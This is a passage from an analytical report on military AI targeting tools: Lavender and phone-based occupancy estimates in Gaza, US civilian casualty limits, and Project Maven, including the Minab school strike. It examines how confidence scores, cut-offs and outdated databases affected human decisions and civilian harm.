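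It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham describes the result in one place as accuracy about "affiliation with Hamas" and in another as the share of targets who belonged to its military wing. Hamas ran Gaza's government, so many more people were affiliated with it than belonged to its military wing. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker flagged by Lavender as a correct result, and the check would have missed the labelling problem.

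Even when Lavender correctly identified a militant, the strike could hit someone else. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man". Other officers described bombing houses after the target had left. Suppose Lavender identifies a militant correctly in 90 per cent of cases, he still has the phone in 90 per cent of those, and he is still in the house in 90 per cent of the remaining cases. Only about 73 per cent of strikes would then hit the intended militant. This calculation does not include harm to anyone else in the house.

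The army made it harder to discover such errors later. Abraham's sources said that it stopped the usual checks after strikes on junior militants, so officers often did not know whether they had killed the target. Body counts might not have revealed the errors either. Common Dreams, reporting on a later investigation in August 2025, quotes an intelligence source as saying that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". If the army had used such records of the dead to test or retrain the model, it could have counted some civilians as correct predictions.

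### Twenty seconds or five hours

The Israeli military (IDF) disputes the claim that officers simply adopted Lavender's lists. The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) contains the IDF's first detailed reply. The IDF (2024) later published a longer explanation, which it updated in October 2026. The three accounts compare as follows.

| | +972 Magazine's sources | Washington Post's sources | Israeli military |
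| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What Lavender provides | A rating from 1 to 100 | A percentage score | Cross-referenced intelligence, with no prediction of who is a terrorist |
| Further checks | For junior militants, whether the target was male | Two pieces of human-derived intelligence, later one, and sometimes none | An independent examination by an analyst, then approval by an intelligence officer |
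| Time to review a target | About 20 seconds | Three minutes to five hours | Not stated |

The review times conflict less than they seem to. B. said he spent 20 seconds checking a junior target's sex, and a separate check of the expected civilian deaths followed. The Post's range covers recommendations from both Lavender and the Gospel, which suggests buildings and other physical targets, and checking a tunnel could easily take longer than listening to a voice. Another of the Post's sources supports B.'s account, saying that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

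The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock early in the war. Reviewing 37,000 names would have taken each of them about 41 minutes at 20 seconds a name, six hours at three minutes a name, or 617 hours (51 twelve-hour shifts) at five hours a name. An army that wanted to attack the whole list within days could not have reviewed every name at length. But it had time for another accuracy check, since even at five hours a name, a new sample of 300 names would have taken only five hours per soldier.

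The check on the target's sex was a weak safeguard. Officers reasoned that a woman on the list was probably a mistake because the armed groups had no women. If Lavender flagged 100 people, ten of them wrongly, and five of those ten were women, removing the women would raise the share of correct targets from 90 to about 95 per cent. But if all ten were men, perhaps because militants had passed their phones to brothers and sons, the check would catch none of the errors. Boys could also pass the check, and one source said that Lavender marked some minors.

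### The military's description of Lavender

In its 2024 reply, the military said that it did not use AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist, and that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. In its updated explanation, the military calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" and adds that an analyst may not identify someone as a target solely because he appears in it. Intelligence officers who identify targets do not decide whether to strike them, and an operational commander must assess each strike individually.

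Some of this is compatible with the officers' testimony. A database can store ratings, and a list of people whom software has flagged as suspected militants is not yet a list of confirmed militants. A rule requiring an "independent examination" sets no minimum time, so an officer might have thought that listening to a voice for 20 seconds complied. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

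The denial that it predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with other evidence. In 2023 the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about software that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. Abraham obtained footage and slides. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", the officer said, adding that people make the eventual decisions. He said the army first used the software in May 2021. He does not name Lavender in the passages Abraham quotes, so he could in principle have been describing a different program. But three people separately told the Post that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to a militant group.

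The military mostly explained what its procedures require. It did not mention ratings, a cut-off, the sample check or the reported change from two sources to one. It also did not say whether officers followed the procedures in October 2023. The testimony is about what officers did, so a stricter written rule cannot refute it.

### Commanders who did not know the origin of a finding

According to the Post, Unit 8200 did not tell senior commanders in its reports whether intelligence came from an algorithm or from human sources. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the commanders saw only the finding. "Everything was treated as the same", a former senior official said, and he was not sure that even the person writing the report knew the difference. The Post describes this as the unit's usual practice but does not document it in any particular Lavender strike.

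A commander in this position could not adjust for the software's known weaknesses. For example, an internal audit had found that some of the Arabic-language systems missed key slang. Hamas operatives often used the word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the software could not tell which meaning was intended. A commander who knew that a finding came from such a system could have asked for a human translation.

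Hiding the origin also weakens any rule that requires two sources. Suppose a commander thinks a man is equally likely to be a militant or a civilian. A phone intercept that is nine times as likely to turn up for a militant as for a civilian raises the odds that he is a militant to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. An equally strong tip from an informant with no connection to the intercept raises them to 81 to 1, or nearly 99 per cent. But if the second item is an algorithm's reading of the same intercept, the probability stays at 90 per cent. If a report makes the two items look alike, the commander could mistake the second for independent confirmation.

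The missing information also matters for any claim about automation bias. These commanders may have relied too heavily on machine findings, but if they thought a human analyst had produced those findings, special trust in machines could not have been the reason.

### Commanders' policy or operators' bias

In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. Many accounts instead describe officers deferring to a computer. Kahn and colleagues say early reporting was probably wrong to suggest that operators had only seconds to decide and made more errors as a result. They cite the Post's investigation.

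That investigation supports the second claim better than the first. It shows the army loosening its own corroboration rule, but it also includes testimony that checking the target's sex was sometimes enough. Kahn and colleagues doubt Abraham's reporting on timing, but it supports their emphasis on policy. His sources said the army approved wholesale use of Lavender knowing that about one name in ten was wrong. One said that "mistakes were treated statistically". Another argued that it was worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant.

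Commanders who understood the 10 per cent error rate and accepted it were making a value judgment about how bad mistakes are. Their choice may be objectionable, but it was not automation bias. Under the decision rule described earlier, striking at 90 per cent makes sense only if killing the wrong person is less than nine times as bad as killing a militant is good, even before counting the family in the house. But if commanders kept assuming 90 per cent accuracy after the cut-off fell, that would be automation bias among the people setting policy rather than the officers checking names. Neither investigation reports what commanders believed about accuracy at the lower cut-offs.

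The officers' motives are mixed. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". This suggests he knew the review checked almost nothing and carried it out that way because the procedure required no more. He also said the system had "proven itself", and that he trusted it more than a soldier who had just lost a friend, since the machine acted "coldly". The officer who added 1,200 names without an order did so in response to a fall in the number of attacks, and may not have had any particular faith in Lavender.

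Ben Daniel also emphasises policy, but much more harshly. He argues that Israel's leaders wanted more destruction than the existing procedures could support, and that AI supplied both the targets and the appearance of thousands of separate lawful decisions. Abraham and Szor likewise conclude from their interviews that the killing of civilians was intentional. One officer told them, "you understand that the objective is to destroy." If they are right, the cut-off was lowered to meet a demand for targets, and showing officers better-calibrated scores would have changed little.

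None of this testimony describes an officer looking at a rating while deciding whether to approve a strike. Officers reportedly received the names that had passed the cut-off and were told to check for a male voice. Lavender is therefore good evidence of what can happen when an army uses a cut-off in place of individual judgment, but it provides very little evidence about whether an officer would treat a displayed 95 differently from a displayed 75. To separate the effects of policy from those of bias, researchers would need records of each person's rating, the cut-off that day, the instructions to the analyst, the time spent and the names that analysts rejected. The military's published explanations don't include any of this information.

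## An occupancy estimate shown as a green light in Gaza

The check for a male voice came before a check of the estimated "collateral damage", the number of civilians a bomb would probably kill. Software produced much of that estimate too, and some officers saw it as a coloured light.

A soldier told the Washington Post, in an investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted, that his unit had orders to estimate civilian casualties for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones that connected to a nearby cell tower to get the number of people in a district, then divided that number by the district's estimated population. The software then showed red, yellow or green for each building. Green meant an occupancy of 25 per cent or less, which was enough to pass the building to a commander, who decided whether to bomb it. The soldier said he was stunned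 by how simple the analysis was.

This number is an estimate of the share of residents still present, not a confidence score. The green light did not show how certain that estimate was.

### Counting people by their phones

In a hypothetical district with 10,000 residents, the tower detects 2,000 phones. If analysts count each phone as one person, occupancy is 20 per cent and the light is green. But if only half the people still there carry a live phone, 4,000 people remain, so occupancy is 40 per cent and the light should not be green.

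Human Rights Watch cites a pre-war count of 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions in Gaza, or about 45 for every 100 residents, so a guess of half is not pessimistic. At that rate, a district of 10,000 people with everyone at home and every phone working would show about 4,500 phones, and counting one person per phone would make it look less than half full. The light would turn green once the count fell to 2,500 phones, with about 5,500 people still there. Many of the people missed would be children, whom the soldier said the formula ignored.

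The soldier does not say whether analysts corrected for this. In a New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley (2024) describes a method that would partly correct for it. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels. If a sector had 4,500 phones before the war and has 900 now, the occupancy estimate is 20 per cent. Children without phones do not distort this ratio as long as families leave together.

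Phones without power make the estimate too low. If 1,800 phones remain in the sector but half have no power, the tower detects 900, and the estimate is 20 per cent when the truth is 40. This was a constant problem in Gaza, where Israel had cut the power lines and the only power station had stopped working. The Washington Post's *Israel touts civilian warning system, but for Gazans, nowhere is safe* (2023) describes a visit to the control room in Beersheba where officers watched a map of these estimates. A near-total communications blackout hit Gaza that evening. If applied literally, the formula would show every district as empty during a complete blackout, and the published accounts do not explain what analysts did about this.

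The population figures may have been wrong as well. In 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake. The data included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census, but Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used them. In the soldier's formula, a population figure that is too low makes occupancy look too high, an error on the side of caution. But if analysts also use the old census to estimate how many people live in a particular house, they will underestimate how many people a strike there would kill.

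### From a district to one house

According to Kingsley, 17 soldiers and officials said that intelligence officers routinely used the phone model to predict civilian deaths, typically assuming that a building's residents had left at the same rate as the rest of the neighbourhood. Abraham heard the same from his sources. The software used the building's size and a list of residents to estimate how many people had lived in each home before the war, then reduced that number by the share who had supposedly left the area. If half the neighbourhood had left, the software counted five people in a house that had held ten, and some of its results were not whole numbers.

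In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a long time checking how many people were in a house and recorded the number in the target's file. One of Abraham's sources said the automated model "was not connected to reality". His unit had once bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

Even a perfectly accurate figure for the district can be badly wrong for a single building. Suppose the 10,000 residents live in 500 buildings, 20 to each, and 2,000 people remain. The district is at 20 per cent occupancy and shown as green whether four people remain in every building or 100 buildings are full and 400 are empty.

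The army often struck a house because a tracking system showed that a wanted man had come home, and a house with one member of a family in it is more likely than most to contain the others. If the army had bombed buildings at random, a prediction of four deaths per building would have been about right on average in either case. But in the district with 100 full buildings, the formula still predicts four deaths for a building with a wanted man at home, though every such building holds 20 people.

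Displaced people also crowded together. On 16 November 2023 a strike that the army said was aimed at a tunnel hit the Malaka family's three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City. Two surviving brothers told the Times that 16 relatives had lived there before the war. They said 52 people were inside at the time of the strike and at least 42 died. The surrounding neighbourhood was largely empty. If its occupancy was 20 per cent, the model would have predicted about three people in the house.

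The method could not have produced 52 at any occupancy rate below 100 per cent, because it only subtracts from the pre-war list. Yet the army knew people were crowding into some areas. The map in Beersheba had blue zones, all in the south, where up to three times the normal population was sheltering.

### What the colour leaves out

A coloured light does not show an estimate's margin of error. Suppose analysts think that between 40 and 80 per cent of the people still in the invented district carry a live phone. The 2,000 phones then represent between 2,500 and 5,000 people, an occupancy of 25 to 50 per cent. Green is correct only at the very bottom of that range, which a commander could tell from the range but not from the light.

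Like the "member" label on Christo, the green light also does not show how far an estimate is from the cut-off. Buildings at 3 per cent and 25 per cent are both green, while a building at 26 per cent is not, although this method cannot measure a difference of one percentage point.

Neither the soldier nor the army has publicly explained why the figure was 25 per cent. A quarter of the residents is two people in a house of eight and 30 in an apartment block of 120, so the same green light can represent very different numbers of deaths. The light also doesn't show the target's value, which the proportionality rule requires a commander to weigh against those deaths. It may have been only a first filter, with a proper casualty estimate to follow, but the soldier did not say what else the commander saw.

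Green also did not always mean the same thing. In the Beersheba control room in December 2023, officials described green zones as places where "up to 75 percent" of residents had fled. Read literally, that includes places hardly anyone had left. +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (2025) quotes an intelligence source who said green meant 0 to 20 per cent of residents remained. These may have been separate displays, but an officer who saw only the colour could not tell which definition applied.

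Some officers seem to have read the colours as permission. Newser's *Israel Is Tracking Those Fleeing Gaza* (2023), a summary of an early New York Times report, quotes a description of what a brigade commander learns from the colours: "you know if you can or can't use your tank, your infantry". None of this testimony compares officers who saw a colour with officers who saw a percentage, which would take an experiment.

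### How many deaths the army permitted

Officers compared the estimate for a house with a limit on civilian deaths. Kingsley reports that the Israeli military had four levels of permitted risk: no civilian deaths, up to five, up to ten or up to 20. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five deaths, and rarely ten or more. At 1 pm on 7 October 2023, an order made 20 the standard limit and let mid-ranking officers apply it to strikes on even the lowest-ranking fighters.

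Abraham's sources said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, where it had previously allowed none. For a few senior commanders, it accepted more than 100. The accounts differ on timing. B. said that the limit was 15 in the first week, though officers barely counted the people in each house at that time, and that it later fell to five and rose again.

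B. complained that the limit of five "made it really difficult for us to attack", because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. This is unusually direct testimony that a number changed what officers did. But their superiors set that limit, so the testimony shows the effect of an order, not of machine advice.

The occupancy estimate could weaken any such limit. At an estimated occupancy of 20 per cent, a building where 100 people lived before the war counts as 20 people and passes under the highest standard limit. A house with 25 pre-war residents would pass even under the limit of five. If true occupancy is 40 per cent, the larger building has 40 people inside, twice what the order allowed. Underestimating occupancy by half has the same effect as doubling the limit, but doesn't require a commander to approve the increase.

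In an order on 8 October, the high command also limited the total number of civilians that strikes in Gaza could endanger to 500 a day. Twenty-five strikes that each endangered the maximum of 20 civilians would reach that limit. Military officials told the Times that it was a precaution meant to limit the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, whose work on doubt in targeting is discussed earlier, warned that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota to fill. The army removed the daily limit two days after the order.

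It tightened the rules for individual strikes on 5 November. Officers then needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when attacking a low-ranking militant who posed no immediate threat to troops. By late January they needed special permission for nearly all strikes that would endanger more than ten civilians, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders.

### American casualty limits

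The United States used fixed limits for more than a decade. Defense Daily, a trade publication, traces them to the first night of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001, when a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. A military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him were bodyguards, and Omar escaped. US Central Command then set limits in advance, so that a commander whose estimate was below the limit could strike without arguing with lawyers. These limits later became known as non-combatant casualty cut-off values.

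*New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (Military Times, 2016) describes a sliding scale of permitted civilian casualties that depended on the target's value and location. The riskiest strikes were referred to the White House. The limits varied widely in both countries' campaigns.

| Campaign | Target | Civilian limit | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Israel, 2014 | Senior militant | 1 | NZ Herald |
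| Israel, from 7 October 2023 | Militant of any rank | 20 | Kingsley |
| United States, Iraq, 2003 | Not specified | 30 | Defense Daily |
| United States, Iraq, from 2007 | Some targets | Up to 26 | Military Times |
| United States, Afghanistan, 2010 | Not specified | 9 | Military Times |
| United States, against ISIS | Low-level commander | Usually 0 | Defense Daily |
| United States, against ISIS, 2016 | Targets in some areas | Up to 10 | Military Times |

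The comparison is rough, since some of these limits cover deaths and others cover deaths and injuries. American officers could also often exceed a limit if a superior approved. Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander in the war against ISIS, told Defense Daily that he sometimes woke the head of Central Command to ask for a limit of 15, and got it "100 times out of 100". Still, Gersten had to call a four-star general for a lower number than mid-ranking Israeli officers could approve themselves in October 2023.

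The Pentagon dropped the limits in 2018, saying that it had not found them "effective or useful". Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, thought they at least made commanders consider civilians, and said that lower limits led to less harm. David Deptula, a retired general, argued that a limit of zero gave ISIS more time to commit atrocities. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting in 2003, objected that the Pentagon did not check predicted deaths against actual deaths, so nobody knew whether the predictions being compared with the limit were accurate. His own team had used old census figures for Iraq. He later helped to develop tools that used phone data, because a live count should be more accurate than an old census, which seems right where the phone network works.

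In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025 and lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force. By August 2026 a partial restoration was possible, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026).

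### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military told the Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". It told Abraham that it assessed the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. In its statement to the Times, it did not address questions about the phone model. An Israeli official in Beersheba said that the evacuation orders, which the map helped to direct, had saved lives. This is plausible, because a district average is much more useful for deciding where to drop leaflets than for making a decision about one house.

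Statistical estimates can also be more accurate than traditional intelligence. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* describes how Allied mathematicians in the Second World War used serial numbers from captured tanks to estimate that Germany was making 246 tanks a month. Spies had estimated 1,400, and German records later showed 245. But the Allies wanted a total, while an Israeli officer needed to know how many people were in a particular building.

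Just Security expects Israel to argue that nothing better was feasible early in the war, and that a rough estimate was better than none. Just Security answers that drones watched all of Gaza around the clock. Officers also had a slower method, tracing the phones of a building's known residents, which could take more than an hour. Ben Daniel cites the army's claim to have attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. At an hour and a half each, tracing residents for every target would have taken about 80 analysts working eight-hour shifts, a large team but not an impossible one. The method would have failed during blackouts, however, including the one that began hours before the Malaka strike.

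The army needed to compare its estimates with the number of people killed to know whether the tools reduced harm, but eleven officers told the Times that it rarely tried to count the dead. From November 2023, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was badly inaccurate, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use drones to check for civilians. According to internal assessments, there was little or no response for at least several weeks.

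Two intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the army was still using the method in the spring of 2025. One said the tables showed his whole area of Khan Younis as green when "it clearly wasn't". The magazine also learned that the army had recently bombed a school and killed three times as many civilians as it had estimated were there.

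## Project Maven from Somalia to the Minab school strike

The main American decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which lets an officer find a target, choose a weapon and order a strike on one screen. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the programme. In an early demonstration, a model that a start-up had trained for $120,000 put a white dot on drone video whenever a certain object appeared. Google supplied some of the first algorithms, but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. The data company Palantir then became the programme's main industry partner and built the Smart System.

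### From a yellow box to a strike order

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the software works. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video for possible targets and put a yellow box around each one. An analyst checks the label. An officer can then select the target, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack. A separate algorithm can rank the weapons. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed the system data from 179 sources.

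*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report, adds that the map outlines friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. The system also includes large language models. According to Air Force Times, the system used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike.

A target's rank measures how much the target would matter if its label were correct, so a site wrongly listed as a naval headquarters could rank near the top.

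### Whether operators see a score

None of these accounts mentions operators seeing a confidence score beside the yellow box or being able to set a cut-off. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) provides the closest to first-hand evidence. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers and contractors who had worked on the system and watched them at a development exercise in June 2023. She reports that users could choose which algorithms to run, but she does not mention a score or a cut-off. She deliberately left out details of the system because the military was still using it, so the omission is weak evidence that neither exists.

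Object-detection software usually gives every possible object a score and draws a box only around those that score above some minimum. If Maven's models work this way, somebody chose that minimum, whether or not operators can change it. A box that barely passed would look the same as one scored near 100, much like the green lights in Gaza.

Probasco found that operators switched algorithms off when they noticed the accuracy falling, so they did not simply defer to the software. Switching an algorithm off is much cruder than raising the confidence cut-off, because it removes every detection, good or bad.

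Other users became less wary. GZERO Media (2026) recounts Manson's description of an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets appeared, with little information about why the software had flagged them. Whether this was automation bias depends on how often the detections were right, which neither GZERO Media nor Kraus reports.

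### Old accuracy tests and newer speed figures

In the best-known test results, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, while analysts from the army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84 per cent of the time. Air Force Times reported that Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

These figures do not show Maven's precision, because the published summaries do not separate the objects the software overlooked from those it labelled wrongly in the missing 40 per cent. The difference matters because labelling a bus as a tank could lead to a strike on its passengers, whereas overlooking a tank would not. The figures also compare the software with analysts, but in practice analysts check the software's labels, and the summaries give no result for the two together.

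CSIS says that the system has improved dramatically since Probasco's assessment, but the newer figures it gives are about speed. Probasco had already found that a targeting cell of about 20 people could perform as well as a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would give each of 20 people 72 seconds per decision if they shared the work equally. GZERO Media reports that language models raised the system's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. None of these sources gives a newer accuracy rate.

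The clearest American example of a bad confidence score comes not from Maven but from an experimental Air Force targeting AI. In 2021, it was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but gave a confidence score of 90 per cent. "It was confidently wrong," Major General Daniel Simpson said, according to Air Force Times. He blamed the training data.

An officer who took that 90 as a probability would expect ten mistakes in every 100 targets but get about 75. Under the decision rule described earlier, a strike at 90 per cent makes sense if a mistake is less than nine times as bad as a correct strike is good, but at 25 per cent the mistake must be less than a third as bad. The example shows how misleading a score can be, but not whether officers would have believed it.

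### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Maven was first deployed in December 2017, at sites including Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where American special forces were stationed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, reports that developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts.

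Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), published in The Intercept, presents the same analysis. It compares the strikes that Airwars attributed to American forces in the two years before December 2017 with those in the two years after. The first two rows and the last row below use figures from Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

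| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the rise in the number of strikes. If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, or 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 deaths came from the higher average per strike.

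That second change could easily be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The difference is roughly six percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 11 points either way.

The increase in strikes is much too large to dismiss in this way, but it has an obvious explanation other than Maven. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened the "near certainty" rules for strikes there. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

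It is also unclear how much anyone used Maven in Somalia. Kraus writes that special operators at first found it useless and disconnected it. They later found it helpful at times, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed. But its detections were still wrong more than half the time. Disconnecting software that performs this badly is not algorithm aversion. We also cannot learn how the software affected officers' judgment from strikes they planned while it was disconnected.

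Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that it reduced harm. That is a fair reading, but the same data do not show that Maven increased harm. Bot Mutiny quotes the Intercept article as saying that a firm conclusion is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. A better test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules of engagement. Palantir told Airwars and the Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny's account of Palantir's reply includes no data.

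### A correct detection and a mistaken strike

Shabibi also describes a strike that did follow a Maven detection. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was focused on the compound, but Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle. It killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said the three were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The American military rejected Barakat's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

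If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The dangerous step was inferring that a vehicle near a raid was a threat. A 99 per cent score for "vehicle", even if perfectly calibrated, would not have indicated whether the people inside were fighters. Shabibi does not report that the commander saw a score, so the case is evidence of how a machine detection can set off an attack, but not of how a confidence score affects the decision to attack.

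Airwars reports that Central Command's chief technology officer credited Maven with helping to identify targets in strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) names Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first civilian to die in strikes that officials acknowledged were AI-assisted. Because the officials were describing the strikes as a whole, we cannot tell from their acknowledgement whether the software flagged the place where he died, or what the officer who approved that strike saw.

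### A thousand targets in a day

By 2026, the military was using Maven on a much larger scale. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. CSIS says this was ten times as many as had been possible before the Maven Smart System.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites and 1,500 air-defence sites. That averages about 340 a day, so the first day's pace was roughly three times the later pace. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the operation used Maven to conduct these strikes. Hudson, a commentator for Foreign Policy in Focus, writes that Maven supported almost all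 of 13,500 strikes.

Klare says commanders could use Maven to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After a strike, the software could process damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. It also suggested which unit should attack and which munitions to use. A strike might therefore count as Maven-supported because the software proposed the target, or only because it matched a target people had already chosen to a nearby ship.

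### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), on land that was once inside the military compound. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, as cited by Air Force Times. The school had its own website and was active on social media.

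The fullest account of what went wrong is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, based on interviews with officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. Erfan (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, published in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration. The headline is misleading, because he describes findings that old intelligence and staff cuts were also to blame.

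American databases still listed the site as military when the strike was planned, although a satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed the change but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, and the correction never reached the people who planned the strike.

They also had little time to find the problem themselves. An order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, and Maven did in minutes what had once taken staff hours. Some people at Central Command expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab file.

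No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site either. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. One person checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleeping would have had less than a minute and a half for each. The old team of ten could have spent about 14 minutes on each, which might have been enough to find a school's website. In practice, planners prepare many targets well before a war, so a full team could have had much longer.

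Accounts differ on Maven's role in choosing the target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site. Klare describes a preliminary Central Command assessment in which the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he considers AI's role unclear. In March, officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology. Former military officials told Semafor much the same.

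These explanations are compatible, because software that relied on a database people had failed to update could have recommended the school. Palantir told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault, and that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. If Palantir was right about its responsibilities, the staff who expected Maven to catch old intelligence were relying on a check that nobody had assigned to it.

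The death tolls also differ.

| Origin of the figure | Deaths | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bloomberg investigation | More than 150, including at least 123 children | Erfan |
| UN mission | 157 | EconoTimes |
| UN and Iranian officials, March 2026 | At least 168, more than 100 of them under 12 | Air Force Times |
| Iranian authorities, range of reports | 155 to more than 175 | Hudson |

### Why a score could not have caught the error

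If the software had shown a score for the Minab site, the score would probably have measured how well the building at those coordinates matched the record of an IRGC facility. It could have been very high even though the record was wrong, because the building was exactly where the database said it was.

Let *s* be the probability that the building matches the record, and *r* the probability that the record is still true. If a building whose record is out of date is no longer a lawful target, the chance that the strike hits a lawful target is at most

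*r* × *s*.

With *s* at 99 per cent and *r* at 98 per cent, the result is about 97 per cent. If *r* is only 50 per cent, perhaps because nobody has checked the site for ten years, the result falls below 50 per cent. For the school, *r* was zero. A screen that displays only *s* will show the same 99 per cent whatever the value of *r*.

Raising the cut-off would not have helped either. An out-of-date record can pass a cut-off of 99 as easily as one of 70, because the error does not lower the score. As with Haque's example of the men opening a gate in Mosul, if the software gives the same score to a working headquarters and to a former headquarters that is now a school, the score is no evidence about which one it is. A recent photograph showing a playground is very good evidence that the site is a school.

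Even a calibrated score could have failed to reveal the error. If engineers checked the system's recommendations against conditions on the ground and found that 2 per cent rested on outdated records, they could lower its scores to an average of no more than 98. The school might still have received a 98, like hundreds of valid targets, because calibration describes a whole group of cases and does not identify the wrong ones. The score could have identified them only if the model had also used information that distinguishes recent records from old ones, such as the date of the last check.

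The blue outlines on Maven's map have a similar weakness. If they depend on the same database, a school listed there as a base gets no outline, and an officer might take the missing outline to mean the site is clear. The published accounts do not include what the map showed at Minab.

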